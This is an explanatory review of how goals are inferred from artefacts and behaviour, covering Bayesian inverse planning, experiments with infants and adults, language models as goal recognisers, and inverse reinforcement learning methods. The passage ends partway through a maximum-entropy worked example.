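# Inferring a maker's goals from artefacts, traces and behaviour

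## What does it mean to infer a maker's goals from what was made?

Inferring a maker's goals means using what an agent did or left behind to work out what it wanted. A "maker" here can be a person, an animal or a computer program, whether or not it set out to make anything. The observer starts from a trace, meaning any lasting physical or recorded effect of the maker's actions. Many traces are artefacts, which are objects the maker produced or altered, on purpose or by accident. Psychologists, computer scientists and archaeologists work on the problem, though they rarely start from the same evidence.

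In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger describe an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-filled crossword and a mobile phone on it. A visitor can tell at a glance that the receptionist was probably restless, had little work to do and meant to be back soon, since few people leave a phone lying about for long. In doing so, the visitor answers three questions: whether an agent was at work, what it did and why. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), who review the psychology of such inferences, treat these as separate tasks, and it is possible to answer some without the others. For example, a visitor can be sure that somebody chewed the pencil and have no idea why.

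Archaeologists often have to ask whether an agent was at work at all. In 2008 excavators in the Hohle Fels cave in southern Germany found a vulture's wing bone, about 40,000 years old, with a V-shaped notch at one end and evenly rounded holes along it. Blowing through a close replica while covering different holes produced recognisable notes, which suggested that the bone was a flute. The regularity of the holes is also a cue that someone made them. According to Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, even infants associate the creation of order with an agent. Flaws can point to a person too. In visual search tasks, people pick out block towers with small, human-looking errors faster than perfectly aligned ones.

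Order alone is an unreliable cue to an agent, because gravity and other physical forces also produce it. Kim and Schachner (2025), in *Sounds of Hidden Agents*, tested whether people take this into account. They showed 60 adults and 60 children aged four to six an animated hill with xylophone bars set into it. A curtain then hid the hill, a descending scale played, and the participants judged whether a ball or a cartoon character called Fred had come out of a pipe at the side. A rolling ball would play evenly timed notes on evenly spaced bars and unevenly timed notes on unevenly spaced ones. Adults tended to choose Fred when the rhythm did not fit a rolling ball, so an evenly timed scale suggested Fred if the bars were unevenly spaced and the ball if they were evenly spaced. Six-year-olds also combined what they heard with what they had seen, while the younger children went by the sound alone.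 Psychologists call the adult pattern "explaining away", because the case for an agent weakens once a physical cause is enough to account for the evidence. The task was easier than an archaeologist's, since the experimenters had told the participants that there were only two possible causes.

### Running causes backwards

Goals cause actions, and actions cause traces. An observer of a finished scene sees only the traces and has to reason back to the goals, which makes the task an inverse problem. This requires a forward model, an account of how goals produce actions and how actions produce traces. The first step is a matter of psychology (bored people do crosswords), and the second is mostly a matter of physics (teeth dent soft wood). *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review written for robotics, also distinguishes the two kinds of model. It describes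 a forward model as a way to predict what a person will do, which an engineer can build into an inverse model that infers the person's beliefs, goals and desires.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares inferring goals from behaviour with vision, which has to recover a scene from an image, the reverse of what computer graphics does. Both problems are ill-posed, meaning that the data do not single out one answer. For example, a pencil may have been chewed out of anxiety, boredom or habit, or by a toddler. An observer needs knowledge from beyond the pencil itself to choose among these explanations.

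Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine that knowledge with the evidence. In words: the probability of a goal, once the observer has seen the trace, is proportional to the probability that the goal had beforehand, multiplied by the probability that a maker with that goal would leave such a trace. In symbols, with g for the goal and x for the trace:

P(g | x) = P(x | g) × P(g) / P(x)

P(g) is the prior, P(x | g) is the likelihood, and P(g | x) is the posterior. P(x) is the same for every goal and only makes the posteriors add up to one.

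Suppose a visitor reaches the desk late in the afternoon and finds the receptionist gone but his phone still there. Before noticing the phone, the visitor thought it 30 percent likely that the receptionist had stepped out for a moment and 70 percent likely that he had gone home. Suppose people leave their phones behind on 40 percent of short absences, but only 2 percent of the times they go home. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.12 for the short absence and 0.014 for going home, so the short absence now has a probability of 0.12 / 0.134, or about 90 percent. Although most people take their phones on short absences, the phone is strong evidence because it is twenty times likelier to be left behind on a short absence than when he goes home.

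Neither those percentages nor the list of hypotheses came from the desk. If the receptionist collapsed and left in an ambulance, the calculation cannot produce that explanation, because the visitor did not think to list it.

The likelihood P(x | g) hides a step, since a goal does not leave a trace directly. Lopez-Brau and colleagues write that step out:

P(x | g) = Σ P(x | t) × P(t | g)

Here t is a trajectory, a complete course of action, and the sum runs over every trajectory the maker might have taken. P(t | g) is the probability that a maker with goal g would take trajectory t, and P(x | t) is the probability that t would leave trace x. Working out the unseen t is called event reconstruction, and experiments suggest that untrained people are good at it.

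### From goals to actions

To find the value of P(t | g) in the equation, the observer needs a theory of how agents choose. Nearly all the formal work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a general description of a situation in which an agent makes a series of choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the usual definition. Golf, an example from Baker and colleagues, fits it well.

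- The states are the ways things can stand: which hole, what score, which stroke, where the ball lies.
- The actions are what the agent can do, such as choosing a club and a type of shot.
- The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. A difficult shot has a wide spread of outcomes. "Markov" means that only the present state matters here, however the player got there.
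- The reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each move from state s by action a to state s′. In golf every stroke costs one point, a reward of −1.
- The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies three steps ahead counts for 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29.

The full definition also includes a probability for each starting state.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The reward function stands for what the agent wants and the policy for how it behaves, and an observer who sees only behaviour is trying to get from the policy back to the reward function. What connects the two is a quantity written Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. It obeys a recursion:

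Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, b) ]

The maximum is over the actions b available in the next state. A shot across the lake and a safe shot around it both use one stroke now, but their Q-values differ because they are likely to leave the ball in different places.

A perfect agent would always take the action with the highest Q. People do not, and an observer who assumed that they did would have to rule out the true goal as soon as the maker put a foot wrong. The common remedy is to assume that the maker is Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q:

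P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Each candidate goal g has its own reward function and so its own Q. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all available actions turns it into a probability.

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. If one of two actions is better by one unit of Q, the agent takes it 52 percent of the time at β = 0.1, 73 percent at β = 1, and more than 99 percent at β = 5. Only the difference in Q matters, so at any given β the agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones, which seems about right for people. The Boltzmann rule also gives equally good actions the same probability. This helps when several routes to a goal are equally short, because a planner that returns just one of them would make the others look like errors, as Lopez-Brau and colleagues point out.

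β determines how much an observer can infer from a single odd action. Baker and colleagues imagine a woman who walks down the street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. An observer who allows her only one fixed destination must attribute the turn to noise, which means assuming a low β. But with a low β, almost any path fits almost any destination moderately well, so her movements are weak evidence of where she is going. With a high β, the turn is strong evidence, and the observer has to look for a better explanation, such as that she changed her mind or that she went to post a letter and has now posted it.

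Boltzmann rationality is more a convenient assumption than a finding about people. Skalse and Abate stress that the real relation between what people want and what they do is far more complicated than any such formula. Even where the formula holds, doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged, so an observer cannot infer the scale of the rewards from behaviour alone.

### Process, goal, values and beliefs

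Someone who asks what a maker was "up to" may want to know any of four things. The process is what the maker did, the trajectory t. The immediate goal is the outcome those actions aimed at. Values are the lasting preferences the maker keeps across situations, and beliefs are the maker's picture of the situation, which may be wrong. Baker and colleagues distinguish goals from values in much the same way, treating general preferences as stable across situations and goals as formed anew in each. In an MDP, a goal can be as simple as one state the agent wants to reach. Representing values requires a reward function that covers many situations, including ones in which the observer has never seen the maker.

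*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine. The process is the walk, and the immediate goal is presumably a cup of coffee. The natural conclusion about values is that this person cares a lot about good coffee, because they made the effort to walk there. Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) propose that even children reason this way, assuming that people weigh the reward they expect against the effort.

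Now suppose that the colleague believes the machine is broken. The walk and the goal are the same, but they no longer support the conclusion about the colleague's values. When an observer has only the action to go on, either beliefs or values could explain it, and separating them takes further evidence, such as the colleague walking past someone who is filling a cup at the machine. The 2009 model of Baker and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent sees its whole environment, so its beliefs match the facts. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, and modelled how observers infer all three jointly from the way an agent moves.

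Inferring someone's goals can also fail because the observer's picture of the world is incomplete. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) considers an observer who has never heard of a postal service and watches someone post a letter. The observer sees a person push paper into a box and walk away. Skill at reading minds does not help much, because the observer lacks a piece of the transition function, the fact that letters put in such boxes are taken elsewhere.

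How accurately an observer needs to infer a maker's goals depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate note that an engineer who wants a machine to copy a skill can use a reward function that misstates the demonstrator's motives, as long as the copy works. Someone who wants to know what the demonstrator cares about needs a reward function that states those motives correctly.

The fields that study the problem differ mainly in which part of the causal chain they can observe. Cognitive scientists typically work from watched actions. They show people an agent crossing a maze, ask where it is heading and compare the answers with a model's, though some now use scenes the agent has already left. Computer scientists work from recorded choices. They use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to compute a reward function that explains observed behaviour, in animals as well as people. IRL is related to revealed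 preference, the idea by which economists infer what people want from what they choose. Archaeologists usually have only the objects and can't watch the actions or question anyone, although they can make replicas and try them out. Artificial agents include both programs that infer what people want and systems whose own goals people would like to know. Watched actions are the easiest starting point, because the observer only has to work back from action to goal.

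## How can a goal be inferred from actions as they are watched?

People begin to infer goals from movement before they can talk. In 1995 the psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues published an experiment in which one-year-olds watched an animation of two circles with a rectangle between them. The small circle kept approaching the large one by jumping over the rectangle. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the rectangle. According to *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), the infants then looked longer when the small circle made its familiar jump than when it went straight across. Novelty alone should have made them look longer at the straight path, which they had never seen. The jump seems to have surprised them because there was no longer an obstacle in the way.

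Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, describe a "teleological stance" in which an infant relates an action to an end state and to the physical constraints of the situation. Under their principle of rational action, a goal explains an action only if the action is the most sensible way to reach that goal within those constraints. The infant does not need to consider what the agent believes. Baker and colleagues note that infants can also use the principle to infer any one of the environment, the action and the goal from the other two. For example, a detour towards a familiar target suggests an obstacle, even if the observer cannot see one.

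Premack and Premack criticised the 1995 study and proposed instead that infants were responding to an "appropriate" change of means. Gergely and Csibra (1997) replied that this was a less precise version of their own account. In *Obsessed with goals*, Csibra and Gergely compare teleological reasoning with learned associations between actions and their effects, and with simulation, in which observers draw on their own capacity to act. They argue that each mechanism relies on its own assumptions, because an action alone does not determine a goal.

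### Inverse planning in a maze

In 2009 Baker and colleagues turned the infants' principle into a calculation and tested it on people watching an agent move through simple mazes. At each moment the agent could stay where it was or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares that no obstacle blocked. Until it reached its goal, it received a penalty of one unit for staying still or stepping north, south, east or west, and √2 units for a diagonal step, which covers more ground. The penalty for staying still gave the agent a reason to keep moving. The model's observer assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it is more likely to choose moves with a lower expected total penalty, and uses Bayes' rule to infer its goal from its moves.

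Suppose a walker at a fork in a path is heading for either A or B, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. The left path reaches A in 3 steps and B in 5, and the right path reaches A in 5 and B in 3. Q is minus the number of steps to the goal, and β is 1. The walker goes left.

P(left | A) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.88

P(left | B) = e⁻⁵ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.12

Since the priors are equal, the probability of A after this one choice is also 0.88. If the walker comes to another fork with the same distances and goes left again, the likelihoods multiply:

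P(A | left, left) = 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98

The multiplication is valid only if the two choices are independent once the goal is fixed. If someone always keeps left out of habit, their choices give the observer much less evidence than multiplying would suggest.

Two left turns are convincing here because the observer assumes the walker is fairly reliable. With β at 0.1, the observer would need twenty left turns in a row to become 98 percent sure of A. The prior matters too. If the observer had first given A only a 10 percent chance, one left turn would have raised it to 45 percent.

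Suppose the walker goes left at the first fork and right at the second. If the observer assumes her goal can't change, the two choices cancel out and the observer is back at 50 percent. Most people would probably say she had changed her mind, so Baker and colleagues built a version of their model in which the goal can change along the way. If the observer allows a 10 percent chance that the walker changed goals between the forks, the same two turns make B 64 percent likely, because the more recent choice now counts for more.

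The researchers compared the changing-goal model with one that kept the goal fixed and another that allowed subgoals, such as a stop on the way to somewhere else. They also tested a simple rule that relied on the agent's latest movements. This rule is an extreme case of the changing-goal model in which the goal can change at every step, so earlier steps give no information about the current goal.

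Baker and colleagues ran three experiments. In one, participants judged the agent's goal while it was still moving. In another, they judged what its goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they used what they had inferred about the goal to predict what the agent would do next. Baker and colleagues report that inverse planning predicted people's judgements with surprising accuracy, and that people were flexible about what could count as a goal. They limit the claim to their simplified displays, where the observer can see the whole maze and every object the agent might want.

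### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The agents in those mazes always knew where everything was, but the hungry student in Baker and colleagues' 2017 study did not. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, visit his campus, which has only two parking spots. As he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck parked there, and goes back to the Korean one.

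Sixteen participants watched this and rated the student's preferences and his initial belief on seven-point scales. They judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. The Mexican truck was not on campus that day, so an observer who considered only the objects on the screen as possible goals could not have reached this answer.

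The researchers modelled the student with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state and has to act on its beliefs about it. For a single action, the observer's calculation is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

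The observer starts with a prior over what the student wants, what he expects and where the trucks really are. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule, with a small penalty for every step. Walking past the Korean truck takes extra steps, so it suggests that he wants something else more and thinks he has a fair chance of finding it. Turning back suggests that he didn't find it.

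In the first experiment, participants saw many scenes of this kind and rated both the agent's desires and what it had believed about the far parking spot. In the second, they also had to infer where the food carts were, by rating six possible arrangements from the way an agent moved. This is possible because a person who goes round a corner to look and does not come back has probably found something worth having there.

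Baker and colleagues tested the full model against three rivals. The first assumed that the agent always knew the true state of the world, so the student would have had no good reason to take a detour. The second assumed that movement took no effort, so the length of a detour revealed nothing about how much he wanted the food at the end of it. The third left out the agent's mind and predicted ratings directly from features of the movement, using 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The full model matched people's ratings closely in both experiments, and the comparisons showed that each part contributed to the fit. The researchers fitted β to the participants' answers, so the match partly reflects tuning. It is still strong evidence that people reason about wants, beliefs and effort together, at least when the scene is small and they know the options.

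### Comparing whole plans

Inverse planning requires more computation as the world grows. The observer usually has to compute a policy for every candidate goal before the agent has taken a step. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) consider this unworkable in all but the simplest problems in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner had proposed a method that requires less computation in 2009 and 2010, which they called plan recognition as planning. It uses planners, existing programs that find an efficient sequence of actions leading to a given goal. The observer solves two planning problems for each candidate goal, as Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*.

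The observer asks the planner for the cheapest plan that reaches the goal and fits the observed actions, and then for the cheapest plan that reaches the goal without fitting them. If fitting the observations makes the plan no dearer, or even cheaper, they are what one would expect from an agent with that goal. If it adds a lot to the cost, the agent probably wants something else. The difference between the two costs can be turned into a likelihood with the same exponential formula as before:

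P(observations | goal) = e^(−β × cost with) / (e^(−β × cost with) + e^(−β × cost without))

At the fork, the lowest-cost plan for A has a cost of 3 if it includes going left and 5 if it does not. With β = 1, this again gives 0.88.

The method also works when some actions go unobserved, because a plan fits if it contains the observed actions in the right order, whatever else the agent did in between. Planning is still computationally hard in the worst case, so Pereira and colleagues later developed a faster approach based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The observer lists each goal's landmarks in advance, then favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already achieved.

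### Mistakes and failed plans

Plan recognition as planning has trouble with an agent whose mistake puts its goal out of reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a maze in which gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on the nearest door, which brings it closer to the gem but leaves it without the keys it needs to reach it. A person watching can tell which gem it wanted. But no plan that includes this mistake reaches the blue gem, so an observer who considers only successful plans has to rule out the true goal.

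Boltzmann-rational agents can make mistakes, but only by choosing badly at individual steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people more often go wrong because they don't plan far enough ahead. In their model, the agent draws a random budget that limits how many possible future states it may examine. It searches until the budget runs out, then carries out a partial plan towards the most promising state it has found. When the plan ends or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and plans again. Because budgets are usually moderate, the agent often looks far enough ahead to make progress but not far enough to notice that it will run out of keys.

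Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) is the inference method for this model. The observer keeps a collection of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. Each new observation raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the rest. The observer occasionally discards weak hypotheses and tries new ones, which can bring back a goal it dropped too early. The observer extends a hypothetical plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every goal.

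The researchers compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, a method that assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent and computes a full policy for each goal. One version of this baseline had an unfair advantage because it received the agent's whole route in advance and could concentrate its computation on the states that would matter. Eight people then judged the agent's goal at regular intervals along ten routes, six of which contained mistakes or ended in failure. The correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the baseline that received the route in advance.

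One route shows where the difference comes from. The agent picks up a key, walks on, and then turns back for a second key that it needs to reach the blue gem. When it turned back, people and SIPS both switched to the blue gem, but the baseline continued to favour the yellow one. The baseline assumes Boltzmann noise, under which undoing a recent step is a fairly ordinary mistake, so turning back is weak evidence of the agent's goal. SIPS assumes that the agent plans ahead and so must have a reason to turn back.

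The pilot study had only eight people, and human-like inferences can still be wrong. SIPS had less of an advantage in accuracy. In the maze with gems, it ranked the true goal first in 74 percent of cases after a quarter of the route, against 44 percent for the advantaged baseline. After three quarters of the route, SIPS was still at 74 percent and the baseline had reached 80. The ordinary version of Bayesian IRL, without the advance information, never did better than chance in this maze because its calculation failed to settle. It also took about 55 minutes to prepare, whereas SIPS took about three seconds.

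Some of the test routes came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, which favours SIPS, so the researchers also tested it on routes produced by five people. Three quarters of the way through these routes, it ranked the right goal first 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent of the time in a task where people stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. It did much worse, at 43 percent, on block-stacking by a simulated agent with a cruder way of judging its progress. SIPS also chooses from a short list of goals supplied to it, and it relies on a rough idea of how the agent plans, which an observer may not have.

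### Learned networks as observers

For every method so far, a researcher had to write the forward model by hand, including the map, the penalty for each action and the way the agent plans. A neural network could in principle learn all this from examples. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on short animations in which two simulated agents pushed objects, chased each other, and helped or hindered each other. People named an agent's goal correctly 97 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a Bayesian inverse planner and 40.5 and 48.5 percent for two neural networks. The networks had only 320 training videos, while the inverse planner, unlike the people, could use the physics engine and planner that had produced the animations.

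A more recent network did better, though with a lot of help. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 destinations. Each pedestrian had stable preferences and might wrongly believe some places were closed. The network received some of a pedestrian's earlier walks and the current walk so far, and had to infer the pedestrian's preferences, beliefs and destination. Earlier walks can reveal a false belief, since someone who stops going to a favourite café may think it has shut.

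Halfway through a simulated pedestrian's walk, the network picked the right destination 36 percent of the time and a Bayesian inverse planner 35 percent. By the end of the walk, the planner was right 93 percent of the time and the network 56 percent. The test favoured the planner, because its formula assumed that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, and the simulated ones did. The network had to learn from examples how routes relate to destinations. It also averaged over all the steps of a walk, which diluted the information from the last step, the most informative one.

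The network was much weaker on beliefs. It correctly classified 76 percent of places as believed open or believed closed, but this figure overstates its skill because most places were believed open. On the places that a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed, it scored 33 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. When the researchers removed the belief component, accuracy on destinations changed by less than one percentage point. The network could therefore predict where people would go without learning much about what they believed. It also learned from labels giving the true beliefs and preferences, which the simulator supplied but recordings of real people lack.

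### Language models as observers

Large language models are trained on a lot of text about what people do and why, so they might be able to infer goals without a handwritten model or special training. Gusmão and colleagues tested four of them on standard planning problems, giving each model the rules of the domain, a list of candidate goals (about 14 on average) and some of an agent's actions. An answer counted as correct if the model ranked the true goal first, alone or tied. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the landmark method for comparison.

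| Observer | 10% of actions seen | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 25 |

GPT-4o did as well as the landmark method when given a tenth of the actions, but it hardly improved when given all of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it guessed from general knowledge about which goals are likely and failed to use the evidence. GPT-OSS, a much smaller, openly released OpenAI model, used the evidence well. Its early lead over the landmark method is partly due to the scoring, though. With a tenth of the actions, it named almost five goals at a time, while the landmark method named between one and two. On a measure that penalises long lists, the landmark method is ahead at that stage, by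 39 percent to 28.

The models' explanations show some of their errors. GPT-4o wrote that no candidate goal included a certain block when several did, and it tended to favour the first goal in the list. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the tests, sometimes settled on one goal too soon, and in one problem it worked out the wrong final stack of blocks although its input included every move. GPT-OSS at times mistook an intermediate arrangement for the finished one. Qwen often returned nothing.

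The set-up may account for some of these failures. The prompt did not indicate that actions could be missing from the middle of a sequence, so some sequences looked impossible, and Qwen in particular sometimes refused to continue because of this. The prompt also required the scores before the explanation. GPT-OSS generated several times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, so it may have reasoned more before answering. The results are good evidence that a model can know a domain well and still fail to track what an agent has done in it, but weaker evidence about the best that language models can do.

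One remedy is to give part of the reasoning to another program. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which five players hold the same secret word and a sixth, the spy, holds a different one. Nobody knows at first who the spy is, so players must infer it from one another's descriptions. Models that explicitly guessed the others' roles before acting did better than those that didn't, and adding a theorem prover to check the descriptions against the words helped further. With the prover, they won 17 percent of their games as the spy, against just under 10 percent for the simplest version. But winning as the spy also depends on blending in, and a role in a word game is much simpler to infer than an open-ended goal. The models, which included GPT-4o and Mixtral, were also old by 2026.

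*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) combines a language model with a Bayesian inverse planner to infer goals from written descriptions. Participants read short descriptions of a game show in which a contestant collects keys to reach one of three trophies, and rated how likely each trophy was to be the goal. The language model translated the same descriptions into code, and the planner then inferred the goal. This combination predicted people's ratings better than language models did on their own, although GPT-4 alone came reasonably close on the simpler scenarios. The language model handled much of the scene description, but the researchers still had to write the program that generated possible maps, and that program could only produce obstacle courses of this kind.

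## How does an algorithm recover a reward function from recorded behaviour?

Most of the observers described so far chose from a supplied list of possible goals. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from recorded behaviour, which can mean finding a separate reward value for every state. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of the problem. The observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment, and must work out what reward function the agent is optimising.

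*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives two reasons for recovering a reward function from behaviour. One is apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from someone who already has it. The other is to find out what a natural system is optimising.

Copying an expert's actions works badly when circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of motorway driving, where the traffic is different every time. A reward function still applies in traffic the expert never met, but writing one by hand is hard. Abbeel and Ng admit that they can drive but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well.

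### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell began by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. A policy π is optimal if switching to another action never leads anywhere better. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the state:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), for every state s and action a

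V(s′) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from s′ onwards if it keeps to the policy.

Suppose a cat can stay where it is or move between the hall and the kitchen, and it always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Working out V for both rooms reduces the condition to requiring that the kitchen's reward be at least as high as the hall's. Rewards of 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall meet this requirement. So do −1 for the kitchen and −5 for the hall, which describe a cat that dislikes both rooms. Rewards of 0 for both also meet it, because any behaviour is optimal for a cat that wants nothing.

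To choose among these, Ng and Russell looked for the reward function that gives the observed behaviour the widest margin over the next best alternative, while favouring rewards close to zero in most states. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the widest margin for the cat comes from giving the kitchen 1 and the hall −1. The cat may prefer the kitchen only slightly, because its behaviour shows which room it prefers but the size of the difference comes entirely from the rule for choosing.

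Maximum margin also handles mistakes badly. If the cat prefers the kitchen but once wanders into the hall, an observer who assumes that everything it does is optimal must infer that the two rooms have exactly equal rewards. A later version by Ratliff and colleagues (2006) allows some disagreement between the agent and the learned policy. But Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it still works poorly when no single reward function makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which is common with imperfect demonstrators.

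### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng found a way for an apprentice to do as well as the expert without knowing the expert's reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the observer can list, such as whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of features in state s, and w is the unknown list of weights. The feature expectations μ(π) are the average discounted totals of each feature under policy π. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expected total discounted reward of a policy is w · μ(π).

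Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same total reward, whatever the weights are. If an apprentice collides as rarely as the expert and spends as much time in the middle lane, it does equally well by the expert's standards, even if it hasn't learned how much weight the expert gives to lanes. This holds only if the list of features is complete, although Abbeel and Ng show that a small omission causes only a small loss in performance.

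The algorithm starts with a random policy and finds the reward weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and looks for new weights under which the expert still beats every policy found so far. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert a lead of more than a small amount ε. An apprentice can then perform within ε of the expert by picking one of these policies at random, with suitable probabilities, at the start of each run.

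The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee this depends on the number of features and the precision required, but not on the size of the world. One test world had 16,384 squares but only 64 features.

The result is less useful for someone who wants to know what the expert cares about. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function. In each round, it chooses weights to distinguish the expert from the policies found so far, and these weights need not resemble the expert's own. Ziebart and colleagues add that many different mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations, and that the method has no principled way to choose among them.

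### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir argue that a typical IRL problem contains too little information for a single answer. They describe an agent that keeps returning to a state in which its preferred action leaves it there 40 percent of the time and takes it to each of two other states 30 percent of the time. It might value any of the three. Their method, Bayesian IRL, therefore gives every possible reward function a probability:

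P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each action and allows for mistakes. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the agent's policy does not change. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the agent is always trying to earn reward, so it never takes an action just to see what happens.

When several reward functions explain the behaviour equally well, the prior P(R) determines which is most probable. If most states probably don't matter to the agent, the observer can use a prior that concentrates each state's reward around zero. If the agent probably has a few definite goals, a prior that favours very high and very low rewards makes more sense. For an adventure game, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player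 has the treasure.

They also prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case. When the observer knows the whole policy and the policy is optimal, the earlier method returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its preference for small rewards is therefore an assumption about the agent.

No computer can list every reward function, so the algorithm samples them. It starts with a random reward function, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects the change depending on how it affects the posterior probability. Over many steps, it visits probable reward functions more often than improbable ones. Each proposal would normally require solving the whole planning problem again. Ramachandran and Amir save time by keeping the current best policy and updating it only when a proposed change makes another action better. *Walking the Values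 in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a sampler with much simpler steps, which scales better and can handle continuous worlds.

The observer still has to decide how to report the samples. Ramachandran and Amir favour the average over the single most probable function, because the posterior often has several separate peaks. They prove that the best policy for the average reward function has the lowest expected loss, which makes the average the right choice for an apprentice. But it can mislead as a description of the agent. If the agent wants exactly one of three places and the observer can't tell which, the average reward function is that of an agent with a mild liking for all three.

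### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues returned to feature matching and asked which of the many distributions over paths with the right feature counts an observer should choose. They took the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the feature counts allow. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons that the features do not support. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path is

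P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ)

where f lists the path's feature counts, θ lists the reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

To find the weights, the algorithm maximises the probability of the recorded paths. The logarithm of a path's probability is θ · f − log Z(θ), and the slope of log Z(θ) with respect to each weight is the count of that feature that the model expects. The slope of the average log-likelihood is therefore

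gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If the people in the record crossed less mud than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers the weight on mud. It repeats the adjustment until the counts match. When the outcomes of actions don't depend on chance, the likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck, but it can still have a flat ridge along which many sets of weights fit equally well.

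A small example has such a ridge. Suppose a walker can choose between two paths to the same place. Path 1 has 2 steps and 1 patch of mud, and path 2 has 4 steps and no mud. The walker takes path 2 on 8 trips out of 10, so path 2 must be four times as probable as path 1:

exp(4 × step weight) / exp(2 × step weight + mud weight) = 4

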